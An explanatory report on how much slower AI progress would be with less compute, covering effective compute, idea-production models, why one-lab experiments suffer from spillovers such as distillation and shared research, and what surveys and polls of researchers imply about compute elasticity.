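# Estimating how fast AI would have progressed with less compute

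## What it would mean for the AI industry to have less compute

In artificial intelligence (AI), compute, or computing power, refers both to the arithmetic that chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and to the stock of chips that perform it. Since deep learning came to dominate the field in the early 2010s, developers have trained their leading systems with several times more compute each year, and the systems have become much more capable. But the field also gained researchers, money, data and better algorithms at the same time, so the historical record does not show how fast AI would have advanced if compute had been scarce.

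That question is about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under conditions that did not occur. Even small counterfactuals about AI are hard to work out from published data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Data on released models do not show how good GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. An experiment could settle that case, but researchers cannot run one on the whole AI industry, because they would need two copies of it, one with nine tenths of its chips removed.

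Forecasts of automated AI research depend on the answer. If AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, they could improve their own software, and the improved systems could then do still more research, all on the same chips. Researchers call this feedback loop a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the main objections to the idea, and concludes that there is a good chance the bottleneck does not bite until the loop's late stages. An essayist for Epoch AI guesses the opposite, while allowing plenty of room for disagreement. A field that barely slows when it loses chips is probably one where extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for missing experiments. (The match is imperfect, because a shortage of chips with today's staff is a different situation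 from a flood of AI researchers on today's chips.)

Governments that restrict exports of advanced chips also do so without knowing how much having less compute slows AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. If research needs chips in proportion to its output, such a shortage slows discovery as well as limiting how many users a company can serve. Anyone who proposes to slow AI by limiting compute also needs to know how long the limit would delay progress. A large cut could conceivably delay it by six months or by ten years, and the longer delay would justify much greater sacrifices.

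### Compute, software and effective compute

AI companies use training compute for the runs that produce released models, and experiment compute for trial runs that test ideas before they go into a released model. R&D compute includes both, plus the compute that runs AI research agents. Most of the companies' remaining compute goes to inference, which here means running finished models for customers.

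The final training run takes up a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public, the estimates were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending. The final run's share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do.

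Software progress is improvement in what a given amount of compute can achieve, through better algorithms, data or training methods. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain since some base year.

Suppose that in 2024 a lab needs 10^25 FLOP to train a model to a certain test score. A year later, a new method reaches the same score with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5. If the lab now uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP for a run with the new method, its effective compute is 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 terms. That is 20 times the starting point, with a factor of 4 from chips and a factor of 5 from software.

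How fast software improves is very uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At 10× a year, one year of software progress could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. At 2× it would take a little over three years, and at 50× about seven months. These estimates assume that software keeps improving at its old pace after the cut, but it may not, because researchers would have less compute for the experiments that produce new methods. Labs that had to train smaller models would also lose part of the benefit of methods they already knew, because some methods are scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute used.

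### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable ones of their time, has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. OpenAI has the clearest record of any single lab's whole fleet of chips, because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that capacity into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The result is 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a seventeenfold rise in two years. These totals include inference, which used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a smaller share in 2024, so R&D compute grew more slowly than the fleet.

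The world's stock of AI compute has grown more slowly than the compute available to the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the global stock tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold. In a more recent count, published in November 2026, Epoch AI found that capacity grew 2.6× in a year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023.

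None of these series shows a decline. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides a longer one, which reconstructs OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and spending estimates. That compute grew at a nearly steady exponential rate. The series do not cover the whole industry back to the early 2010s, so they cannot rule out a dip in some early year. They do cover the years in which compute became the field's largest expense, and compute rose throughout those years.

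### Different kinds of "less"

Having less compute could mean a compute cut, in which the level of compute falls, for example to a tenth, or a growth freeze, in which it stays constant. People who disagree about the effects of less compute may have different events in mind. If a lab's compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, a freeze takes about 20 months to leave it with a tenth of what it would have had. A cut to a tenth does so immediately. Even a lab that loses nine tenths of its chips still has its best model and can keep training it at a tenth of the former rate.

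In a milder case, compute would keep growing but more slowly, and this may happen without anyone choosing it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* points out that the leading labs cannot outgrow the global supply of chips forever. If two labs hold a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world triples its own, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Epoch AI also expects longer lead times to slow growth, since a lab can rent a few hundred chips immediately but may wait years for a giant data centre or a new chip factory. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and use.

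It also matters whose compute shrinks. If only one lab loses chips, it can still adopt ideas from better-supplied rivals (economists call this spillover), but if the whole industry is short of chips, it has no such rivals to learn from.

The effect of having less compute also depends on when the reduction starts. An industry that loses compute today still has strong models, many known methods and the knowledge that scaling up has worked. An industry that had only a tenth of the compute throughout the past decade might have missed some of those methods, or found them and seen little use in them, because they help mainly in large models. Evidence about one case may not apply to the other, which matters because export controls and proposed limits concern the future and most of the available data are about the past.

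A limit on compute may apply only to training runs, or to experiments as well. If OpenAI divided its R&D compute spending as it did in 2024, a rule against large final training runs would directly affect about a tenth of that spending, and the company could use the freed chips for experiments. It could not compensate in this way if it had fewer chips for everything. It could still protect research for a while by serving fewer customers, but this would reduce the revenue that pays for more chips.

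An estimate can hold staff fixed, so that the same researchers share fewer chips, or it can let staffing change. Companies might hire more researchers with the money they save on chips, or they might lose researchers who want to work where there are more chips. Whitfill and colleagues consider it plausible that slower growth in compute would come with slower growth in staff, in which case the fixed-staff calculation understates the effect of having less compute. AI agents that do research also need chips to run, so a cut in compute is partly a cut in labour.

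### Delay and lost progress

A slowdown is commonly expressed either as a shortfall in effective compute at a given date or as a delay in reaching a given level, and the two numbers can look very different. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and software efficiency 10× a year, so that effective compute grows 50× a year, or 2,500-fold in two years. If training compute is frozen and we assume, for illustration, that software progress is unaffected, effective compute grows only 100-fold in two years, leaving it at one twenty-fifth of the level it would otherwise have reached. Reaching that level would take about 3.4 years instead of two, a delay of 1.4 years.

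Having a twenty-fifth of the effective compute and reaching a capability 1.4 years late are two descriptions of the same event, although the first sounds much more severe. The slowdown factor is the time needed to reach a given capability with less compute, divided by the time needed without the reduction. Here it is 3.4 years divided by 2 years, or 1.7. For policy, the delay is usually more useful to know than the reduction in effective compute, because a capability's benefits and dangers begin when it arrives.

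Slower compute growth would delay some AI capabilities longer than others. Whitfill and colleagues forecast the time horizon of AI agents, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. They compared a continuation of past compute growth with OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. In the slower scenario, agents that complete one-month tasks half the time are forecast to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards that milestone happens after growth has slowed. The dates are based on the trend from 2019 to 2025 and will change if it does, but any lasting slowdown would delay harder milestones more.

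### A simple model of research

To turn a loss of compute into a loss of software progress, most forecasters start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here A is the quality of software, for instance the compute-equivalent gain since a base year, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is research effort, the combined input from researchers (human or AI) and experiment compute. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software, which is R^λ divided by A^β, up to a constant. When the difficulty exponent β is positive, each further doubling of software quality takes more effort than the one before.

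The exponent λ describes how the speed of research progress depends on the amount of research effort at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. There is reason to expect λ to be below 1. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that a factory with twice the inputs can always make twice as many of the same goods, whereas two research teams that do the same work find hardly anything more than one team would.

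The equation does not specify how R depends on compute. The compute elasticity is the percentage change in research effort when experiment compute changes by one per cent and all else is fixed. If the elasticity is 0.4, which is within the range that surveys of researchers suggest, cutting experiment compute to a tenth divides research effort by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. With λ equal to 1, software progress also becomes about 2.5 times slower at the moment of the cut. If λ were 0.5, it would become about 1.6 times slower.

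The calculation applies an elasticity, which describes the effect of a small change in compute, to a tenfold cut. That cut equals about 229 successive cuts of 1%, and the formula assumes that each one slows software progress by the same proportion. This could easily be wrong, for example if some experiments are worthless below a minimum size. The elasticity itself is also disputed. Whitfill and colleagues treat experiment compute as the whole of research effort, which implies an elasticity of 1, so with λ equal to 1 the same cut would make software progress ten times slower. They note that equating the two rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

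The 2.5 is not a slowdown factor either, because it leaves out the loss of training compute. To reach the same capability, the industry would have to make up for that loss with extra software progress, which gets harder to achieve as A rises. How much this adds to the slowdown depends on β.

In the same equation, a growth freeze doesn't reduce research effort at first, because the chips are all still there. But progress slows as the easy improvements run out, because effort no longer grows to compensate. If software starts out improving 10× a year, R stays constant and β is 0.25 (an illustrative value), the pace falls to about 4.3× a year after one year and 2.3× after three. Hiring would slow this decline, as would better AI research agents if they don't need more chips to run.

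## Why cutting one lab's compute does not answer the question

The ideal experiment would take two identical copies of the AI industry, remove 90% of the compute from one, and measure how long each took to reach some capability, such as completing month-long software tasks. The ratio of the two times would be the slowdown factor for an industry-wide compute cut.

There is only one AI industry, so an experimenter would have to compare smaller units, most obviously labs. If a leading lab agreed to work with a tenth of its chips for two years, the experimenter could compare its progress with that of its rivals. But that lab could still learn from labs with many chips, which no lab could do if the whole industry were short of them.

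### Interference

Standard methods of causal inference assume that there is no interference, meaning that treating one unit does not affect the outcomes of the others. This is part of what Donald Rubin in 1980 called the stable unit treatment value assumption, as *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (2025) explains. The assumption is safe in a trial of a blood-pressure drug, because one patient's pill does not affect another patient's blood pressure. The difference between treated and untreated patients therefore also shows the effect of giving everyone the drug. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) defines this effect, the total average treatment effect, as the difference in average outcome between treating all units and treating none. The slowdown from an industry-wide compute cut is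 a total average treatment effect. Assigning the cut to labs at random would reveal it only if the labs did not interfere with each other.

A similar problem arises in vaccine trials. Vaccinated people are less likely to infect their neighbours, so unvaccinated people in a well-vaccinated town also fall ill less often. Comparing the two groups within that town therefore understates the difference between vaccinating everyone and vaccinating no one. Likewise, a lab with few chips benefits from research that its rivals do with many, so comparing the labs understates how much progress would slow if they all had few chips.

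Experiments in online marketplaces have measured how large the error can be. Listings on the rental site Airbnb compete for the same guests, so changing the pricing of one listing also affects bookings at others. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) compared an experiment that randomised individual listings with a simultaneous one that randomised clusters of similar listings. It estimated that interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the effect found with individual listings. According to *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), earlier studies and simulations put the bias between a third of the true effect and its full size. In marketplaces the error usually exaggerates the effect, because treated listings take business from untreated ones. Among AI labs the error probably mostly understates the effect.

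### How a lab with less compute still gains from others

Published research is the most open channel. A lab that lost most of its chips could still read all the papers it reads now. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, give the example of residual connections, which let each layer of a neural network add to its input instead of replacing it. Language models commonly use them, but the idea owes much to work in computer vision. They also note that academic research often inspires OpenAI's work. This influence also creates errors in regressions of progress on a lab's own spending.

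Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that other labs can build on a finished training run. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Meta was training its Avocado model using Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese labs and other foreign competitors had previously used Meta's open Llama models to build rival tools, and eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* describes reports of frustration inside the company afterwards.

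Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including the results of failed experiments, which papers seldom report. Meta recruited Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a lab with less compute.

A lab can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of these, and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Labs with plenty of compute also distill other labs' models. Elon Musk admitted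 in court that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026).

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can bring a lab very close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, though it calls the evidence patchy. The method doesn't need much data either. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Distillation also lets the copying lab skip some research, since it acquires a capability without having to discover how to produce it.

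Anthropic argues that people who don't know about these campaigns wrongly take the Chinese labs' rapid progress as evidence that export controls fail. Anthropic is not neutral, since it supports the controls and competes with the labs it accuses. It also has not shown how much of their progress came from Claude. But its reasoning is sound. If a lab with few chips advances partly by copying models that other labs trained on many chips, its progress makes chips look less important than they are.

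Finally, a lab can benefit just from learning that something is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect and cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing little more than the outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Those labs knew the approach worked before they committed chips to it, but if the whole industry were short of chips, some lab would still have to find that out first.

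### What a one-lab cut would measure

A small model shows how much these channels could distort the result. The formula and the values of s are only illustrative. Let a lab's research effort be

R = own^(1−s) × pool^s

where "own" is the research that the lab does itself, "pool" is the research available to it from the whole industry, and s is the weight of the pool. Let the compute elasticity of own research be 0.4 in every lab, so that a tenfold cut divides own research by about 2.5. If the cut applies everywhere, the pool shrinks by the same factor, and effort also falls 2.5 times, whatever the value of s.

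Cutting compute at a single lab that contributes little to the pool reduces the lab's own research by a factor of 2.5 but leaves the pool the same. The lab's effort therefore falls by a factor of only 2.5^(1−s), which is 1.6 if s is 0.5 and 1.3 if s is 0.75.

An experimenter would have to infer the effect on the industry from the result at one lab. The last two columns of the table show this inference for a trial in which effort at the treated lab falls by a factor of 1.6.

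| Weight of the pool (s) | Fall at one lab if the true elasticity is 0.4 | Industry-wide fall if the one-lab trial finds 1.6 | Elasticity implied by that finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 times | about 6 times | 0.8 |

So the same measurement could mean that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce the industry's research effort by a little over a third or by more than four fifths. Repeating the trial at other labs, one at a time, would make the estimate of 1.6 more precise but would not determine s.

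The problem may be smaller than the model suggests, because the model assumes a lab can use the pool without spending compute. In practice, a lab needs compute to find out whether a borrowed method works in its own models. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy. If a lab needs its own chips to use other labs' ideas, cutting only that lab's compute also reduces what it gets from the pool, so the result is closer to that of an industry-wide cut.

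Forecasts can also blur the distinction between cutting one lab's compute and cutting every lab's. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models a tenfold cut at an artificial general intelligence (AGI) company and includes no term for what the company learns from others. Its equations therefore suit a company that works in isolation, or an industry in which all labs lose compute together, but not a lab that loses compute while its rivals keep theirs.

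### How large the spillovers are

Innovation economists have tried to measure how much firms gain from each other's research and development (R&D). A paper cited by Epoch AI found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%, an elasticity of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Calculating s also requires the elasticity for the firm's own R&D. If the elasticity for other firms' R&D is 0.25, s would be about 0.5 if the firm's own elasticity were also 0.25, and about 0.25 if it were 0.75. However, market value is a poor measure of research output, since investors also consider that better-equipped rivals may win customers. The effect of a 10% change in R&D also may not predict the effect of a tenfold change.

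Epoch AI uses the figure to argue that spillovers are too weak to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. That may well be right, but spillovers can distort a one-lab trial even when they don't fully make up for the disadvantage. With s at 0.5, the lab with less compute still falls behind its rivals, but the experimenter records 1.6 when the answer for the industry is 2.5.

Some evidence comes from AI itself. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to attribute differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to each model. Over the period, progress shared across developers had the same effect on scores as multiplying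 training compute by 7.5. They also found that shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to shrinking the smallest model that could reach a modest score.

This does not mean that s = 0.5, because the estimate of shared progress includes anything that improved at many labs at once, even if each lab discovered it independently. Mertens and colleagues also count the "teacher" models whose outputs a developer trains on as one of that developer's own advantages, though these models may belong to a rival. The factor of 7.5 also depends on the sample. For the 122 models from major developers alone, the regression coefficients imply a factor of only about 2.2, with a margin of error wide enough to include no shared progress. The study shows that neither shared nor private know-how is negligible, but this rules out little more than the extreme values of s.

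### Biases in the other direction

Some side effects of a one-lab cut would make compute look more important than it is. Researchers who need chips could leave for a rival, as many already leave universities for AI companies. Their departure would slow the lab that lost compute and might speed up the labs it is compared with. In an industry-wide cut, they would have no well-supplied lab to join. Suppose the lab in the illustration also loses half its researchers, and its own research has an elasticity of 0.6 with respect to staff. Its own research then falls 3.8 times instead of 2.5. With s at 0.5, the lab's effort falls about 1.9 times, which is still less than the 2.5 times an industry-wide cut would cause. With s at 0.25, it falls 2.7 times, so the trial overstates the effect.

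Rivals could also buy or rent the chips that the lab gives up. Competition between labs does not prevent such deals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. SpaceX had bought Anthropic's competitor xAI that February. The site has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. That deal was voluntary, but a lab forced to give up its chips would probably find buyers or renters too.

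The resulting bias need not be large. If five labs have equal compute and one loses nine tenths of it to the others, the other four can each add 22.5% to theirs. At an elasticity of 0.4, this raises their own research by about 8%, so without spillovers the measured gap would be a factor of 2.7 instead of 2.5. The bias would be larger if a single rival took all the chips and the experimenter compared the lab with that rival.

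The comparison labs would also lose the discoveries that the treated lab no longer makes. They would do worse than they would have without the trial, so the gap between them and the treated lab understates the effect of the cut. Suppose the treated lab used to supply a quarter of the pool, and s is 0.5. The pool shrinks by 15%, which lowers effort at the other labs by 8% and makes the treated lab's total fall 1.7-fold instead of 1.6-fold. An experimenter who compares the labs still finds a ratio of 1.6, because the smaller pool affects all of them equally.

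If spillovers are as strong as the documented cases suggest, a one-lab trial would probably understate the effect of an industry-wide cut. But this is a guess about how several unmeasured effects balance out, and if the lab lost many of its staff, the trial could overstate the effect instead.

### Why the usual remedies fail

When units affect each other, experimenters often randomise whole groups. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes trials that assign entire communities to receive a vaccine or not. These trials can allow for infections within a community but not between communities, a condition statisticians call partial interference.

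In a more elaborate version, called a randomised saturation design, experimenters first draw a treatment share for each group at random and then choose which individuals in the group to treat. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) analyses these designs. In a trial in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, researchers randomly assigned villages to different dosages of a health programme and then chose households within them. They could measure spillovers by comparing untreated households in treated villages with households in villages that had no programme. Economists have run similar experiments with cash transfers, school vouchers, help with finding jobs, and loans (*Selective Randomization Inference for Interference*, 2026).

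If there were many separate AI industries, an experimenter could cut compute at none of the labs in some, at half the labs in others, and at all the labs in the rest. Comparing the industries with no cuts to those with cuts at every lab would answer the question directly, and the industries with cuts at half the labs would show how much the labs with less compute gain from the others. But the frontier labs all belong to one industry. Dividing them by country does not separate them, because papers, open weights and, if Anthropic is right, millions of Claude's answers have crossed between the United States and China.

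Even if the labs were independent, there would be too few of them. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* warns that a two-stage design needs enough separate groups for valid inference, and that it may not be feasible when the sets of people who influence each other overlap. Suppose an experimenter cut compute at three of six independent frontier labs, chosen at random. Three labs can be chosen from six in 20 ways, so even if compute had no effect, the three labs with less compute would be the three slowest in one trial out of 20. If there were two national clusters and the experimenter cut compute in one, that cluster would be the slower one half the time by chance.

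Another remedy is to alternate between treating everyone and treating no one. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) describes these switchback experiments, which the ride-hailing company Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash have used. Switchbacks avoid interference between units because the whole market changes at once. But according to *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020), they are unbiased only if one period has no effect on the next. Yesterday's fares may have little effect on today's taxi rides, but a training method discovered while chips were plentiful remains available after they become scarce. A cut lasting a few months might also have most of its effect later, by preventing experiments that would have improved the next generation of models.

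Ho and Whitfill suggest randomising compute budgets among individual researchers, since there are far more of them than labs. But the researchers would still read the same papers and know which methods had already worked at labs with far more compute.

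## Asking researchers, and why their intuitions are thin

The easiest substitute for the missing experiment is to ask AI researchers, who would have to work with fewer chips and who regularly decide which experiments get compute. Forecasters rely on their answers. The compute elasticity of 0.4 in the examples above comes from a few informal polls and a large adjustment by the forecasters who used them.

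### Why experience is a poor guide

Hardly anyone now working in AI has seen the field's compute shrink. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, and the median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI. That person started around 2018, when deep learning already dominated the field, and has only seen compute grow. Some researchers have had less compute for a while, for instance after moving from a company to a university, but the rest of the field kept its compute and went on publishing.

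Researchers do notice the experiment they couldn't fit into the budget. If a lab runs its most promising ideas first, that experiment is the least promising one it considered, so losing it makes little difference. Suppose a lab can run 100 experiments a month. A 1% cut removes the hundredth on the list, while a tenfold cut removes everything from the eleventh onwards. A researcher who often goes without the hundredth has never lost the eleventh, and will probably underestimate the effect of a large cut because they are thinking of a small one.

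Labs have also hired people, written software and picked research questions on the assumption that each researcher will have a certain amount of compute. After a sudden tenfold cut in compute, many of those researchers would be waiting for chips. Over the following years, labs could adapt by designing experiments more carefully, stopping failed runs sooner and doing more theory. Someone who imagines such a cut pictures the idle team but may overlook the adaptation, and so may think compute matters more than it would in the long run.

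A cut in compute would also slow progress only after a delay. A lab that lost its chips would still have the results of its past experiments, so its next few improvements could use methods it had already tested. Researchers who went through a brief shortage may remember that progress continued, even though the experiments they skipped might have mattered a year later. Some of these biases make compute seem more important than it is and others make it seem less important, so shifting all the answers in one direction would not correct them.

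### Halving the inputs of the past decade

The largest survey on the subject is by Grace and colleagues, most of whom work at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. In one question, respondents estimated how much AI progress would have been lost if only half as much of some input had been available over the past decade. The inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computation, work on larger datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

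Respondents thought AI progress would have slowed most if the cost of computation had fallen less, and least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. But they thought every input had contributed substantially, and individual answers varied widely. Grace and colleagues take the fairly even results as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress.

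The inputs are less directly comparable than they look, because the computing question was worded differently, in a way that matched earlier surveys. Respondents were asked what would have happened if computing costs had fallen about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If costs actually fell 100-fold, half as far would be a tenfold fall, and the same budget would buy a tenth as much compute at the end of the period, whereas the question on researcher effort only halved it. Respondents may therefore have ranked computing first partly because they were imagining a larger reduction.

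Labs have more compute partly because chips are cheaper and partly because labs have raised their spending. Some respondents may have assumed that companies would raise their budgets to make up for more expensive chips, and others that budgets would stay the same. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for both chips and researchers, and both contribute to better algorithms. The estimated losses therefore cannot be added up or read as each input's share of the credit.

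A more basic reason for doubt is that some respondents may have misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues suspected this after receiving many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. An answer of 100% means that halving one input would have stopped all AI progress for a decade, which is hard to believe of any input on the list. Some people may have entered the share of progress that would have remained instead of the share lost, though this can't be confirmed from the published results.

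Other answers in the survey also depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put full automation of all occupations at 2116, although the two events are very similar. For the first event, the median wait was 17 years when respondents gave the year by which they thought it 50% likely, and 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Estimating how a decade of AI progress would have gone with less compute is unlikely to be any easier for them.

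The AI Impacts question has one advantage over the polls that forecasters use more often, because it concerns the whole field rather than a single lab. But it describes a milder shortage that built up over years, so even accurate answers would be weak evidence of how losing nine tenths of today's chips would affect progress.

### Polls about a tenfold change

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supports AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years. It uses polls that address a compute cut more directly. In these polls, machine-learning researchers estimated how much faster their "overall research progress" would be with ten times their present compute, and how much slower with 10% of it.

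On Twitter, 185 people answered the question about having more compute. The median answer was in the upper part of the range from 1.2 to 2 times faster. Six AI safety researchers answered both questions on Slack. Their median answers were 1.18 times faster with ten times the compute and 0.6 times the present speed with a tenth of it. Individual answers for a tenth of the compute ranged from a fifth of the present speed to no slowdown.

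Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 for frontier researchers, an adjustment they call speculation. They reasoned that the six people on Slack seemed to need less compute than the Twitter respondents, who might in turn need less than researchers at frontier labs. In their table of assumptions, however, they describe the 40% as a survey result. The adjustment is probably in the right direction, but its size is a guess, and it raises the estimated slowdown from about 1.7 times to 2.5 times.

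The same group's later model also uses a factor of about 2.5 for the change in research effort when experiment compute changes tenfold around its present level. The group says that interviews and surveys informed this choice. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), only some of the model's parameter values rest on empirical data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

A similar estimate comes from LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about automated AI research takes place. It puts algorithmic progress at about half its speed after a fivefold compute cut, if the number and quality of human researchers stayed the same. The calculation assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which gives a slowdown of 2.2 times. As a check, replacing the square root with an exponent of 0.43, derived from the AI 2027 figures, gives a slowdown of 2.0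 times.

If AI systems did all the research, the same estimate puts the slowdown at about 3.5 times, because fewer chips would then also mean fewer researchers.

The table below gives each answer as an elasticity so that the answers can be compared. Because the polls asked about the speed of progress, the conversion assumes that λ, the exponent on research effort, is 1.

| Question | Answer | Implied elasticity |
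|---|---|---|
| Ten times more compute, 185 people on Twitter | 1.2 to 2 times faster, towards the upper end | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Ten times more compute, six safety researchers | 1.18 times faster | 0.07 |
| A tenth of the compute, the same six | 0.6 of present speed | 0.22 |
| A tenth of the compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for frontier researchers | 0.4 of present speed | 0.40 |
| A fifth of the compute, LessWrong estimate | 0.5 of present speed | 0.43 |

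The two highest elasticities agree closely, but they are not independent, because the LessWrong calculation used the AI 2027 numbers as its check. The factor of 2.5 in the later model comes from the same group that made the original adjustment. The apparent consensus around 0.4 could therefore rest largely on one informed guess. The respondents' own estimates are all lower, at least at the median.

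The answers from the six safety researchers also suggest that the elasticity varies with the amount of compute. They expected to lose much more from a tenfold cut than they would gain from a tenfold increase. This makes sense if staff soon become the bottleneck when chips are added, and compute does when chips are scarce. In that case the elasticity would keep rising as compute fell, and an estimate based on small changes would understate the damage from a large cut. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for a little of this when they extend their 40% to a thirtyfold cut, putting the remaining speed at about 22% rather than the 26% or so that a constant elasticity would give. Six answers are too few to show how steeply the elasticity rises.

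### Asking about abundant labour instead

Some researchers have answered the reverse question, about having far more labour and the usual compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked each to imagine that 30 AI copies of every employee worked at 30 times human speed, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. The copies would run on additional chips of their own.

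The interviewees first considered one of their own projects that had taken at least a month, and then the pace of the field. Most thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. The interviewees expected AI progress to go only about 2 to 20 times faster, even with 900 times the labour.

If every researcher thinks 30 times faster and the chips stay the same, each hour of thought comes with a thirtieth of the compute. Research then slows as much per hour of thought as it would under a thirtyfold compute cut, but researchers fit in 30 times as many of those hours. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this equivalence to turn their poll figure into a forecast. At 22% of the normal speed per hour of thought and 30 times as many hours, research would go about 7 times faster.

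The same reasoning can be applied in reverse, starting from the interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the typical answer at about 5 times faster. They double this to 10 for software progress alone, because about half of recent AI progress came from growing training compute, which extra labour would not speed up. Elsewhere they guess that having 30 times as many researchers, apart from their speed, would contribute a factor of 3. Removing that factor leaves about 3.3 from faster thinking. Dividing by 30 implies that, after a thirtyfold compute cut, research with normal staff would proceed at 11% of its normal speed.

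So the interviews point to half the speed that Kokotajlo and Lifland derived from the polls. With a constant elasticity, a tenfold cut in compute would slow software progress by a factor of about 4.4 based on the interviews, compared with 2.5 based on the polls. The difference is easy to miss because their final forecasts for the speed-up from superhuman AI researchers are nearly the same, at 26 times using the polls and 24 times using the interviews. The forecasts agree largely because the poll-based one includes a deduction for the lack of diversity among AI copies and the interview-based one does not.

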